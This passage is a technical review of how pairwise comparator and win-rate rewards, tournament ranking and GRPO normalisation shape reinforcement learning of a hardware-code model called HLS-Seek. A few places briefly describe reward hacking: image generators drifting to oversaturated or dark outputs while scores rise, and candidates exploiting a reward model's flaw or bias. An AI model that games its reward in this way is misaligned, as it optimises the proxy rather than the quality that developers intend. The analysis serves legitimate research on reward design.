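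The ten dropout passes could already produce cycles, and they can also change how candidates rank if the code averages probabilities instead of scores. Suppose one candidate scores 6 higher than another in one pass out of three and 1.5 lower in the other two. Its average lead is 1, but its average win probability is 0.45. HLS-Seek sends a candidate to real synthesis if the variance of its score over the passes exceeds 0.1, so among the remaining candidates the choice of what to average should affect only near ties.

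The conversion does bound the reward. If A's score rises from 1 to 5, its reward goes from 0.745 to 0.993, and a further rise to 50 adds less than 0.01. The bound is useful when the training code adds the quality reward to the others. With raw scores and equal weights, D would get 1 for format, 1 for compiling, 1 for correctness and −1 for quality. Its total would be 2, the same as for a candidate that fails its tests. The problem could be much worse, because Bradley-Terry training allows an arbitrary offset in each kernel's scores. With an offset of −5, all four working candidates would rank below a broken one.

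Apart from the bound, the conversion changes little when scores are close, because the logistic curve is almost straight near its middle. The gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 between the example scores become gaps of 0.139, 0.147 and 0.269 between the rewards. The proportions are nearly the same, so the advantages are too.

A comparator that reads both candidates together, or a prompted judge, has no underlying scores, so the training code has to build a ranking from the verdicts. Averaging over several opponents reduces the effect of errors in individual verdicts.

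### Cheaper ways to rank a group

A Siamese comparator encodes each candidate separately, so comparing all 120 pairs in a group of 16 takes only 16 encodings, or 160 with ten dropout passes. Skipping comparisons would therefore not benefit HLS-Seek.

A judge that reads two candidates at once has to run once for every pair. This takes a lot of compute when the judge is a large language model and the candidates are long. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) reports that two complete reasoning traces can exceed 160,000 input tokens. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to rank candidates with fewer comparisons.

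The cheapest approach gives each candidate a single opponent. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, use it to train models that play characters in dialogue. Their method, PPR-GDE, works as follows:

1. The code splits the group at random into pairs.
2. A judge model compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time.
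3. If both verdicts name the same winner, the winner gets a positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one. If they disagree, the code drops both candidates from the update.
4. The code scales each winner's reward by the length of the shortest winner in the group divided by the winner's own length, so a winner twice as long as the shortest gets half the reward.
5. It adds a bonus for candidates whose meaning differs from that of others in the group, then computes advantages over the remaining candidates.

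Swapping the order of the candidates filters out only some guesses, because a judge that guesses at random still picks the same candidate in both orders for half of the pairs. The length rule would also work badly for hardware code. HLS-Seek's version of gemver, for example, is faster than GPT-5.1's but longer.

The result also depends on which candidates happen to be paired. With the four example kernels and a judge that makes no mistakes, A always wins and D always loses. B loses only when it meets A, which happens in one of the three possible pairings, and C then beats D. B therefore wins two thirds of the time and C one third. These rates match the hard win rates from the full round robin, so, leaving aside the length rule and the bonus, random pairing is right on average but very noisy in any single group.

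Comparing every candidate with the same opponent keeps a candidate's score from depending on which opponent it happens to get. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on agents that plan trips using search tools. The policy first writes one candidate, the anchor, by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. It then samples the other candidates with more randomness. The judge compares each sampled candidate with the anchor in both orders and scores the quality of both. The code then sorts the sampled candidates by score and places the anchor among them by its average score, which gives a full ranking after $G-1$ comparisons.

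Zhang and colleagues point out that this loses small differences between the sampled candidates, because they are never compared with each other. A perfect Bradley-Terry comparator wouldn't have this weakness. With B as the anchor, it would give A, C and D win probabilities of 0.622, 0.378 and 0.182, which is the right order. But a language-model judge gives rough scores, and two plans that both clearly beat the anchor may get the same score.

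To separate such candidates, ArenaRL adds a knockout tournament. The anchor comparisons provide the seeding, a provisional ranking that determines the pairings. The top seed plays the bottom seed, the second plays the second from bottom, and the losers are eliminated. Candidates that survive longer rank higher, and those eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores from the earlier comparisons. In the example, with correct seeds, A beats D and B beats C, then A beats B in the final. C places third because its average is higher than D's. Without seeding, A might meet B in the first round, which would send C to the final and rank it above B. A group needs $G-1$ comparisons for seeding and another $G-1$ for the tournament.

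The tournament yields places, which the code turns into rewards between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{G-1}$$

The best candidate has rank 0. The reward is a quantile reward because it depends only on the share of the group ranked below the candidate. For four candidates it gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the same as the hard win rate whenever the verdicts contain no ties or cycles. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and all three beat D, the hard win rates are 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, but the quantile rule still has to rank one of the three first. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adopts both the seeded tournament and the quantile reward. It also strengthens the update for individual steps that the judge identifies as decisive in a winning plan, with more weight on steps from later rounds.

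Reasoning Arena keeps more information about margins by fitting a score to each candidate. Zhou and colleagues train a model on mathematics problems and call the judge only when an automatic checker marks every solution in a group correct or every one wrong. As each solution finishes, the judge compares it with the best, the median and the worst of those already finished. The second solution to finish has one opponent, the third has two and every later one has three, so a group of eight needs at most 1 + 2 + 3 × 5 = 18 comparisons. The code calls the judge once per pair, with the two solutions in random order.

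Raw win rates would be misleading here because the candidates face different opponents. Suppose the judge had compared only A with B, A with D, and C with D. B's win rate would be 0.378, because it met only the best candidate, and C's would be 0.731, because it met only the worst. A Bradley-Terry fit corrects for this. A leads B by 0.5, A leads D by 2 and C leads D by 1, so B must be 0.5 above C. Zhou and colleagues find the scores $s$ that minimise

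$$-\sum_{(i,j)} \Big[o_{ij}\log \sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1-o_{ij})\log \sigma(s_j - s_i)\Big] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the outcome for $i$, which is 0.5 for a tie, a set value above 0.5 for a win, and one minus that value for a loss. The sum counts each comparison once in each direction. The last term penalises large scores, which keeps them finite even if a candidate wins every comparison. It also means the scores can still be determined when no chain of comparisons links some candidates. The code then rescales the fitted scores so that they run from 0 to 1.

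The penalised fit can misrank candidates when comparisons are scarce. With only the three comparisons above, and the exact win probabilities as outcomes, it gives B about −0.04 and C about 0.15, so C still ranks above B. A group of eight has up to 18 comparisons out of a possible 28, which should make such errors much less common. The rescaling keeps the relative gaps, turning 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 into 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, but it stretches a group of near ties across the whole range, as hard counting does.

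The number of comparisons per group grows as follows:

| Scheme | Formula | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | Judge calls per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs (PPR-GDE) | G/2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| One anchor (ArenaRL) | G − 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 2 |
| Seeded single elimination (ArenaRL, ArenaFlow) | 2G − 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 2 in ArenaRL |
| Live opponents with fitted scores (Reasoning Arena) | at most 3G − 6 | 6 | 18 | 42 | 1 |
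| Round robin | G(G − 1)/2 | 6 | 28 | 120 | 1 or 2 |

With HLS-Seek's group size of four, seeded elimination and live opponents need no fewer comparisons than a round robin. With a group size of eight, ArenaRL's tournament needs fewer comparisons than Reasoning Arena's scheme but more judge calls (28 versus 18), because it runs each comparison in both orders.

Two other approaches avoid pairwise judging during reinforcement learning. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts all the candidates into one prompt and has the policy write a score for each, which GRPO uses as the rewards. This takes one call per group, though the prompt grows with the group. To teach the policy to judge, *URPO* also trains it on answers with a known ranking and rewards it by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Song and colleagues use comparison data to train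 a judge that scores one answer at a time. During training, the judge writes several evaluations of a preferred answer and several of a rejected one, and the method compares the two sets of scores to teach a consistent scale. The trained judge needs $G$ calls per group.

### How well the cheaper rankings hold up

Zhang and colleagues state that ArenaRL's seeded elimination estimates advantages almost as accurately as a round robin. Their evidence is indirect. They trained a separate agent with each ranking scheme, using groups of eight, and had two language models compare its trip plans with reference plans from strong commercial models. The table gives the average share of comparisons that each agent won:

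| Ranking scheme used in training | Comparisons per group | Wins against reference plans |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| One anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

In the Swiss system, candidates with equal records meet over a fixed number of rounds. Double elimination removes a candidate after two defeats, and ArenaRL's version starts from a random draw.

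Seeded elimination and the round robin differ by only 0.4 percentage points, and with 250 tasks in the test set, chance alone could easily move each figure by about three points. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the two, and it can barely distinguish seeded elimination from double elimination. On two of the five kinds of task, the agent trained with seeded elimination beat the one trained with the round robin. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeding filters out noise, but a difference of about three points on 50 tasks could easily be chance.

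A direct test would rank the same groups with both methods and compute Kendall's τ between the rankings. Swapping B and C in the four-kernel example leaves five of the six pairs in order and gives a τ of 0.67. The test would show how often the ranking that takes less compute goes wrong, and whether the errors fall on the best candidates or only in the middle of the group.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, as in ArenaRL's, the choice between the two rankings makes little difference to the trained model, at least at a group size of eight. Their model averages 53.9 on six reasoning benchmarks after training with live opponents and fitted scores, 53.5 after training with a full round robin, and 46.3 after training without a judge.

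Group size had a much larger effect than the choice of ranking scheme in ArenaRL. Moving from 8 to 16 candidates with seeded elimination raised the share of wins from 32.5% to 41.8%, a bigger difference than that between the best and worst of the five ranking schemes. Seeded elimination needs 30 comparisons for a group of 16, about as many as a round robin needs for a group of 8. When each comparison takes a lot of compute, the best use of a ranking scheme that needs fewer comparisons may therefore be to compare more candidates, provided that the policy can generate them with little enough compute.

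## What group normalisation does to win-rate rewards

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With win rates, the mean is fixed in advance, and the division removes most of the difference between a narrow win and an overwhelming one.

### Why the average stays at one half

The four win rates in the previous section's example averaged 0.5, and the same holds for any $n$ eligible candidates, with $n$ at least 2, as long as $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$ for every pair. The sum of all the win rates includes each pair twice, once from each side:

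$$\sum_{i} r_q(i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(p_{ij}+p_{ji}\right) = \frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{n}{2}$$

Dividing the sum of the win rates by $n$ gives a mean of 1/2. The proof doesn't use scores, so it also holds for comparators that produce cycles, and for hard win rates if every comparison has exactly one winner. The result can fail if the judge's preference depends on the order of the images. Wang and colleagues define the win rate over ordered pairs, so if the code runs the judge separately for each order, a judge that always prefers the first image would give every image a win rate of 1.

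Failed candidates lower the average over the whole group. If $c$ of the $G$ candidates are eligible and the rest count as 0, the win rates add up to $c/2$ and the group average is $c/(2G)$. The exception is $c = 1$, where the lone working candidate gets a reward of 1 and the average is $1/G$. For a group of four:

| Working candidates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

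The average therefore can't even distinguish one working candidate from two. If each candidate passes its tests independently with probability $p$, the expected average is

$$\frac{p}{2}\left(1+(1-p)^{G-1}\right)$$

The first part is the expected value of $c/(2G)$, and the second adds the extra $1/(2G)$ that a group gets when exactly one candidate works. With four candidates, the sum is about 0.20 at a pass rate of 30% and 0.5 at 100%, so a higher pass rate alone could produce the rise in HLS-Seek's quality reward.

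*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) trains models to write long texts with rewards from tournaments within each group. It monitors the training reward only to check that the reward computation works, and measures progress with separate evaluations. For hardware, an engineer could measure progress by synthesising a sample of the policy's designs at regular intervals, or by having the comparator judge them against a fixed set of old designs. The second option is faster, but the comparator's errors affect it.

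### Near ties get full-size updates

The four working kernels from the previous section have scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. Suppose the policy later writes four kernels that the comparator can hardly tell apart, with scores a hundredth as large. A beat D with probability 0.88 in the first group, but does so with probability of only 0.505 in the second. After normalisation, the two groups look almost the same:

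| Candidate | Win rate | Advantage | Win rate, scores ÷ 100 | Advantage, scores ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.745 | 1.19 | 0.503 | 1.18 |
| B | 0.606 | 0.52 | 0.501 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.459 | −0.20 | 0.500 | −0.17 |
| D | 0.190 | −1.51 | 0.496 | −1.52 |

The standard deviation of the win rates is about 0.205 in the first group and 0.0025 in the second. Dividing by each group's standard deviation multiplies the deviations from the mean by about 5 in the first group and about 400 in the second.

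This applies to any reward, not only win rates. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that GRPO's advantages stay the same if every reward in a group is shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive factor. The average squared advantage in a group is always 1 unless all the rewards are equal. In a group of two, one candidate gets +1 and the other −1, whether the first wins with probability 0.99 or 0.501. Zou and colleagues add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing, but this weakens the update only if the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

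The comparator is probably least reliable on such groups, because HLS-Seek's training data leaves out close pairs. Its scores are also noisy. The threshold for real synthesis allows a variance of 0.1 over the ten dropout passes, so the average of the ten can have a standard error of up to 0.1, twenty times the gap between A and B in the near-tied group. Unless the noise shifts all four scores together, the ranking could easily be due to chance.

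Random errors partly cancel over many updates because they favour different designs in different groups, but a steady bias doesn't. Suppose the comparator adds 0.01 to the score of any kernel that uses a certain coding habit, and a group contains four equally good kernels, two with the habit and two without. The win rates are 0.502 and 0.498, and normalisation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. This pushes the policy towards the habit as strongly as if the habit doubled the circuit's speed. Such groups are likely to become more common as training makes the policy's candidates more alike.

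### Why lowering the quality weight may do nothing

An engineer who distrusts the comparator might reduce $\lambda_q$, the weight on the quality reward. This has no effect in groups where all the candidates pass every other check. In those groups the format, compilation and correctness rewards add the same constant $k$ to each total, and the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{k+\lambda_q r_q(i) - \left(k+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_q\right)}{\lambda_q\,\text{std}(r_q)} = \frac{r_q(i)-\tfrac{1}{2}}{\text{std}(r_q)}$$

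Group normalisation cancels both the constant and the weight. Cutting the weight $\lambda_q$ from 1 to 0.01 changes the advantages only through the small constant in the denominator. It doesn't make the KL penalty relatively stronger either, because GRPO keeps the penalty as a separate term.

The weight $\lambda_q$ does matter in mixed groups. If D compiles but fails its tests, and all four weights are 1, the totals for A, B, C and D are 3.677, 3.5, 3.323 and 2, and the advantages are 0.83, 0.57, 0.30 and −1.70. Most of the spread comes from D's failure, so A leads C by only 0.53, compared with 1.39 when all four designs work. C gets a positive advantage even though it is the worst of the working designs. Lowering $\lambda_q$ to 0.1 reduces A's lead over C to 0.08.

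The comparator's influence therefore grows as the policy improves. Early in training, many groups contain failures, and the updates mostly favour working code. Once nearly every candidate passes its tests, the comparator determines almost all of the reward signal, whatever the value of $\lambda_q$.

### The illusory-advantage argument

Wang and colleagues used the danger of dividing by a small standard deviation to argue against pointwise rewards. In image generation, they found that pointwise reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores. GRPO then divides by a tiny standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and since the size of the update is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$, trivial differences in score have large effects. They call this an illusory advantage and say it leads the policy to optimise for small score gains that come from the reward model's biases. With one reward model,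 their generator drifted towards oversaturated images, and with another, towards unnaturally dark ones while the scores kept rising.

One proposed remedy is to replace the scores with win rates. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is larger and dividing by it amplifies differences between rewards less.

This doesn't work for soft win rates. The four near-tied kernels have win rates between 0.496 and 0.503, so the standard deviation is again tiny. The advantages are almost exactly those GRPO would compute from the raw scores, as they are for any group of close scores. If pointwise scores produce an illusory advantage here, soft win rates from the same model do too.

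Wang and colleagues use hard win rates, which keep the standard deviation large. For four candidates without ties or cycles, it is 0.373. But hard counting leaves out the margins, so the advantages in that case are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Hard counting can amplify near ties that pointwise scoring would leave small. If four candidates score 1, 0.99, 0.98 and −5, normalising the raw scores gives the three good ones advantages close to 0.58, and the update mainly makes the bad one less likely. With hard win rates, the first candidate's advantage is 1.79 higher than the third's, more than 200 times the gap with raw scores.

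Hard counting limits the advantage of candidates that a reward model wildly overrates. If one of eight images exploits a flaw in the model and scores far above the other seven, which have similar scores, raw scores give it an advantage of about 2.65. A hard win rate of 1 gives it about 1.53. Soft win rates don't reduce the advantage in this way when the comparator gives the exploit a win probability near 1 and rates the other seven as equal.

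Wang and colleagues also argue that picking the better of two similar images is easier than scoring each one accurately. Normalisation doesn't affect this advantage, which concerns the judge's accuracy. If their pairwise judge ranks more close pairs correctly, the updates will point in a better direction, even though they are no smaller. They report less reward hacking with win rates, and a more accurate judge could be part of the reason. This argument doesn't apply to HLS-Seek, whose comparator scores each candidate separately.

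A more direct remedy is to leave out the division. A variant called Dr. GRPO does this, and Lee and colleagues build their method on it. With soft win rates, A's advantage is then 0.245 in the original group and 0.003 in the near-tied one, so near ties have little effect on the policy and $\lambda_q$ works as a weight again. With hard win rates, A gets 0.5 in both groups, so removing the division helps only if the rewards still contain the margins. But small, genuine improvements in a design also have less effect without the division.

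Lee and colleagues go further and discount individual comparisons. They use the fact that subtracting the mean amounts to averaging the differences from every member of the group:

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(r_i - r_j)$$

One method replaces each reward with a range and shrinks the difference between two rewards when their ranges are wide. In one example, three answers have ranges centred on 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. The middle answer is 0.12 below the first and 0.10 above the third, so its unadjusted advantage is (−0.12 + 0.10)/3, or about −0.007. The first answer's range is wider than the other two, so the method multiplies the −0.12 by 0.72 and the 0.10 by 0.94, and the advantage becomes about +0.002. Discounting an uncertain comparison can therefore reverse the direction of an update as well as reduce its size.

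### What training with win rates optimises

With an ordinary reward, GRPO's updates raise the policy's expected reward on average. They can't raise the average win rate within a group, because it is fixed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives what the updates do instead.

For any possible output $y$, let $\text{own}(y)$ be the reward it can expect when the policy writes the rest of the group, and let $\text{ext}(y)$ be the total reward that the rest of the group can expect when $y$ is present. With an ordinary reward, $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every $y$, since other candidates' rewards don't depend on it. Gao and colleagues consider updates of the form

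$$g_\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\Big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the change in the policy's parameters that makes $y$ more likely. They prove that raising the group's average reward requires $\alpha = 1$, which gives a candidate full credit for its effect on the others. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, gives $\alpha = -1/(G-1)$ instead. A candidate then gains credit for lowering the rewards of the rest of its group.

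With win rates, one candidate's gain is always the others' loss. Suppose D's score in the four-kernel group rises from −1 to 1. D's win rate rises from 0.190 to 0.618, a gain of 0.428, and the other three lose 0.428 between them. In general the win rates in a group add up to $G/2$, so $\text{ext}(y) = G/2 - \text{own}(y)$, and

$$\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{own}(y) + \text{constant}$$

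The constant has no effect on the expected update. At $\alpha = 1$ the expression is constant, so the expected update is zero, as the fixed average implies. At GRPO's value of $\alpha$, the factor $1-\alpha$ equals $G/(G-1)$, which is positive, so the updates favour outputs that tend to beat the policy's current outputs.

The factor matters when the win rate is only one part of the reward. If a candidate in a group of four gains one point of an ordinary reward, the group mean rises by a quarter of a point, so the candidate's lead over the mean grows by only three quarters of a point. A one-point gain in win rate doesn't change the mean, so the lead grows by the full point. Without division by the standard deviation, the win-rate reward would count 4/3 times as much as its weight suggests, relative to the rewards for format, compilation and correctness. Gao and colleagues describe the effect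 as harmless for Pref-GRPO, Wang and colleagues' method, when the win rate is the only reward.

Group normalisation weakens a diversity bonus. In a group of two, each candidate is equally far from the other, so both get the same bonus and subtracting the mean removes it. In a group of four, a bonus based on average pairwise distance keeps a third of the weight it would need to raise the group's average reward, and in a group of eight it keeps three sevenths. The role-playing method from Cao and colleagues, described in the previous section, combines wins with a bonus for candidates that differ from the rest. If that bonus is also based on average pairwise distance, GRPO weakens it while strengthening the wins.

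Gao and colleagues checked the identity by computing every possible group for small sets of answers, including cases where the total is constant, as it is for win rates. They also trained a nine-billion-parameter model with diversity bonuses, and all 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact prediction ended close to it. None of their training runs used win rates. The identity assumes that the code doesn't divide by the standard deviation and that the total is constant. It describes HLS-Seek only roughly, because HLS-Seek does divide and its total can vary when candidates fail their tests.

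### Cycles and the minimax winner

Suppose a comparator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the policy writes mostly A, C wins most often, so the updates move the policy towards C. Once it writes mostly C, B wins most often, and once it writes mostly B, A does. The updates therefore cannot be climbing any objective, because that objective would have to rise at every stage and still return to its starting value.

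Gao and colleagues show that, when the policy chooses among a fixed set of answers, the win-rate update is the gradient of an objective if and only if the comparator's margins are additive. The margin of A over B is the amount by which A's chance of beating B exceeds one half, and additivity means that the margin of A over C equals the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. A cycle always violates this condition, because its margins are all positive and additivity would require them to sum to zero.

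Strictly, the margins of most Bradley-Terry comparators aren't additive either. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the two smaller margins are 0.231 each and sum to 0.462, while the margin between the best and the worst is 0.381. This does little harm in practice, because the output with the highest score has the highest expected win rate whatever the policy currently writes. The updates therefore keep favouring that output and don't cycle between outputs.

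Within a single group, a cycle can cancel itself out completely. Suppose a group contains A, B and C, and each beats the next with probability 0.8. Every candidate has one likely win and one likely loss:

$$r_q = \frac{0.8+0.2}{2} = 0.5$$

All three advantages are zero, although the comparator gives the favoured candidate in each pair a win probability of 0.8. Counting each comparison as a win or a loss gives the same result, since each candidate wins once. But if C beats A with probability 0.79 instead of 0.8, the win rates become 0.505, 0.5 and 0.495, and subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22.

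Zero is a sensible answer if the cycle is real, because none of the three designs is then the best. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a concept from social choice theory that still works in this case. The minimax winner is a policy that wins at least half of the time, on average, against any other policy. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use the same concept under the name von Neumann winner and write it as

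$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big]$$

Each policy is a player in a game, and its payoff is its chance of winning a comparison. For the three-way cycle with equal probabilities, the solution, called the minimax winner, writes A, B and C a third of the time each. Any policy that wrote mostly one of them would lose to a policy that wrote the one that beats it. If a single set of scores explains all the preferences, the minimax winner always writes the top-scoring output.

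Finding the solution seems to require training two policies against each other, which is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough, because the game is the same from both sides. The policy plays against its own samples, and each output's reward is its win rate against the current policy. A round robin within a GRPO group estimates exactly this quantity. (Swamy and colleagues rescale it to run from −1 to 1.)

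Swamy and colleagues' guarantee applies to the average of all the policies during training, not to the last one. The average policy's distance from the minimax winner is at most twice its average regret, which is how much better the best fixed policy would have done in hindsight. This regret shrinks towards zero as training continues, but the current policy can keep circling the solution. In one experiment, they trained a simulated four-legged robot with preferences in which each direction lost to the directions just ahead of it. The robot's final position kept sweeping around a full circle during training, so the direction in which the last checkpoint walked would depend on when training stopped.

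In a simpler experiment with three options, Swamy and colleagues created preference cycles by combining the preferences of three groups of people, each consistent on its own. Win-rate training found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a policy trained on a learned reward model typically settled on a single option. When the researchers flipped some of the preference labels at random, training on a reward model did noticeably better than win-rate training on several control tasks, since fitting a model to many comparisons averages out the noise.

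Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group can change the mix of outputs that training favours. Suppose output A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The minimax winner produces A and B a sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time, because C never loses badly. But in groups of two, GRPO's advantages depend only on which output wins, so A's large margin over B counts the same as the two narrow ones, and the balanced policy produces each output a third of the time. Vojnovic and Yun show that for groups of two, the reward part of GRPO's objective matches that of Nash learning from human feedback, an earlier game-based method, with preferences that record only which output has the higher reward.

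How often cycles occur depends on the comparator. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model judges often produce them when comparing answers on several criteria. Asking for a separate verdict on each criterion reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. Separate verdicts also weaken the theory, because the proofs for training a policy against itself rely on the minimax theorem, under which the value of a game doesn't depend on who chooses first. That theorem no longer holds when a policy has to do well on whichever criterion is worst for it. Hardware has five measures of quality, so a prompted judge of circuits could also produce cycles. HLS-Seek avoids this by combining the five measures into a single label before training the comparator, so the labels contain no cycles.

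## Training a hardware-code model on a comparator's judgement

A comparator can only rank kernels that work, so the policy first has to learn to write them. Zou and colleagues start from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open seven-billion-parameter coding model, and train it in three stages on 12,661 applications from public datasets. The first two stages are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The third is GRPO with the comparator.

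The first stage covers 11,230 applications. Each prompt describes a kernel and gives target figures for speed and resource use, and the example answer is a design with those figures. The examples include slow and wasteful designs so that the model learns what different pragmas do, not only which work best. The second stage covers 418 applications and uses only efficient designs. A kernel often has just three to five designs that no other design dominates, so Zou and colleagues add others that are close to these in quality and differ from one another. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 supplies a step-by-step rationale for the pragmas in each example.

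GRPO uses the remaining 1,013 applications. Each of the 12,500 steps samples one group of four candidates for one application, so each application comes up about 12 times.

### Correctness before and after GRPO

The table shows how often each model's code passes its functional tests. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt passes, and pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five does. The ForgeHLS test set has 108 applications, and HLS-Eval, a separate benchmark, has 43 kernels.

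| Model | ForgeHLS pass@1 | ForgeHLS pass@5 | HLS-Eval pass@1 | HLS-Eval pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 24.1% | 63.0% | 16.0% | 41.9% |
| After the supervised stages | 66.7% | 79.6% | 50.7% | 60.5% |
| After GRPO | 71.3% | 84.3% | 68.9% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.1% | 80.6% | 71.7% | 79.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the supervised stages. GRPO adds 4.6 percentage points to pass@1 on ForgeHLS and 18.2 on HLS-Eval. With five attempts, the final policy outperforms GPT-5.1 on both benchmarks, although on HLS-Eval it solves only one more kernel (35 versus 34).

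The compiler and the tests provide the reward for correctness, and the comparator only ranks candidates that have already passed. Zou and colleagues present the HLS-Eval results as evidence for their proxy reward, but they don't report a GRPO run without the quality reward, which would show how much of the gain depends on the comparator.

### The circuits on 30 kernels

To compare hardware quality, Zou and colleagues prompt four models for code that minimises latency and resource use. Each model writes five candidates per kernel, and the comparison uses its best working design. Zou and colleagues don't say how they pick the best when one design is faster and another uses fewer resources.

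The comparison covers the 30 kernels, out of 151 in the two benchmarks, for which all four models wrote working code. Most of the others are excluded largely because the model from Gai and colleagues solves only about 31 of the 151 within five attempts. Many of the remaining kernels are simple, such as a NAND gate and an eight-bit comparator.

HLS-Seek has the lowest latency on 19 kernels, GPT-5.1 on 11, SAGE-HLS on 8 and the model from Gai and colleagues on 2. The counts add up to 40 because a tie counts for every model that shares it. Of its 19 kernels, HLS-Seek wins 14 outright and ties on 5. In three of those ties, its design matches GPT-5.1's on all five measures.

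Dominance is much rarer. HLS-Seek's design dominates SAGE-HLS's on five kernels and is never dominated by it. It dominates the design from Gai and colleagues on four kernels and is dominated on one, but only 20 kernels allow a comparison because their designs exceeded the 30-minute synthesis limit on the other ten. HLS-Seek and GPT-5.1 each dominate the other on three kernels. One of GPT-5.1's three is portfolio_opt, where HLS-Seek's design takes almost 14 times as many cycles and uses more of every resource.

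HLS-Seek beats GPT-5.1 mostly by building larger circuits. Its design is faster on 18 of the 30 kernels and slower on seven. Of the 18 faster designs, 15 use more lookup tables than GPT-5.1's. For video_proc, its design is four times as fast as GPT-5.1's but needs 63,162 lookup tables instead of 245. The partial credit in the comparator's labels encourages the model to gain speed by using larger circuits.

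This approach doesn't always produce the fastest circuit. SAGE-HLS's NAND gate takes 512 cycles and HLS-Seek's takes 514, so SAGE-HLS wins on latency, even though its circuit uses 28,333 lookup tables, compared with 85 for HLS-Seek's. Counting wins on latency gives this two-cycle difference the same weight as the fourfold gain on video_proc.

### The GEMVER case

Zou and colleagues' most detailed example is the matrix-vector kernel gemver. GPT-5.1's version keeps each running total in a single variable and reads the matrix column by column. The reads compete for the same memory, and the circuit takes 8,042 cycles. HLS-Seek's version stores forty totals in an array and splits the loop. This lets the synthesis tool spread the array over several memories and work on several totals at once, which cuts latency to 1,938 cycles.

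The circuit is 4.1 times as fast but uses 5.5 times as many lookup tables (17,716 instead of 3,202), twice as many DSPs and almost 18 times as many flip-flops. An engineer with room on the chip would probably accept the extra hardware use.

Zou and colleagues don't establish that the policy discovered this restructuring through reinforcement learning. The policy could have learned it in the supervised stages from the restructured programs in HLStrans. Zou and colleagues don't show what the policy wrote for gemver before GRPO. Gai and colleagues' model, which had only supervised training, also gets gemver down to 2,617 cycles and uses about half as many lookup tables as HLS-Seek's design. Most of the speed-up over GPT-5.1 is therefore possible without reinforcement learning.

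### Equal time, unequal steps

The main argument for the comparator is that it makes a long training run affordable. Zou and colleagues compare their run with one in which the synthesis tool supplies the quality reward, and give both 73 hours:

| | Real synthesis | Comparator with fallback synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 180 seconds | 8.8 seconds, plus fallback synthesis |
| Steps completed | 1,460 | 12,500 |
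| Lowest latency | 3 of 30 kernels | 19 of 30 kernels |
| Dominance over the two HLS baselines | 2 | 9 |

The 12,500 steps with the comparator take about 31 hours. The other 42 hours are spent on real synthesis of candidates for which the comparator's uncertainty is too high. Completing all 12,500 steps with real synthesis would take about 26 days, so the run is 8.5 times as fast. Without the fallback to real synthesis, it would be about 20 times as fast.

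Both runs last 73 hours, so the comparator run gets more than eight times as many updates. The comparison shows that the comparator is the better use of that time on this equipment, but not that its reward is as good per step as the tool's. A real-synthesis run with as many updates might well produce better circuits. Zou and colleagues could have tested this without a 26-day run by synthesising designs from the comparator run's policy after 1,460 steps. Even that test would somewhat favour the comparator, because over half of its early candidates trigger real synthesis.

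The real-synthesis run helps make up for the missing comparison before and after GRPO. If it started from the same supervised model, that model led on only three kernels even after 1,460 more updates, so the supervised stages alone are unlikely to explain the lead on 19.

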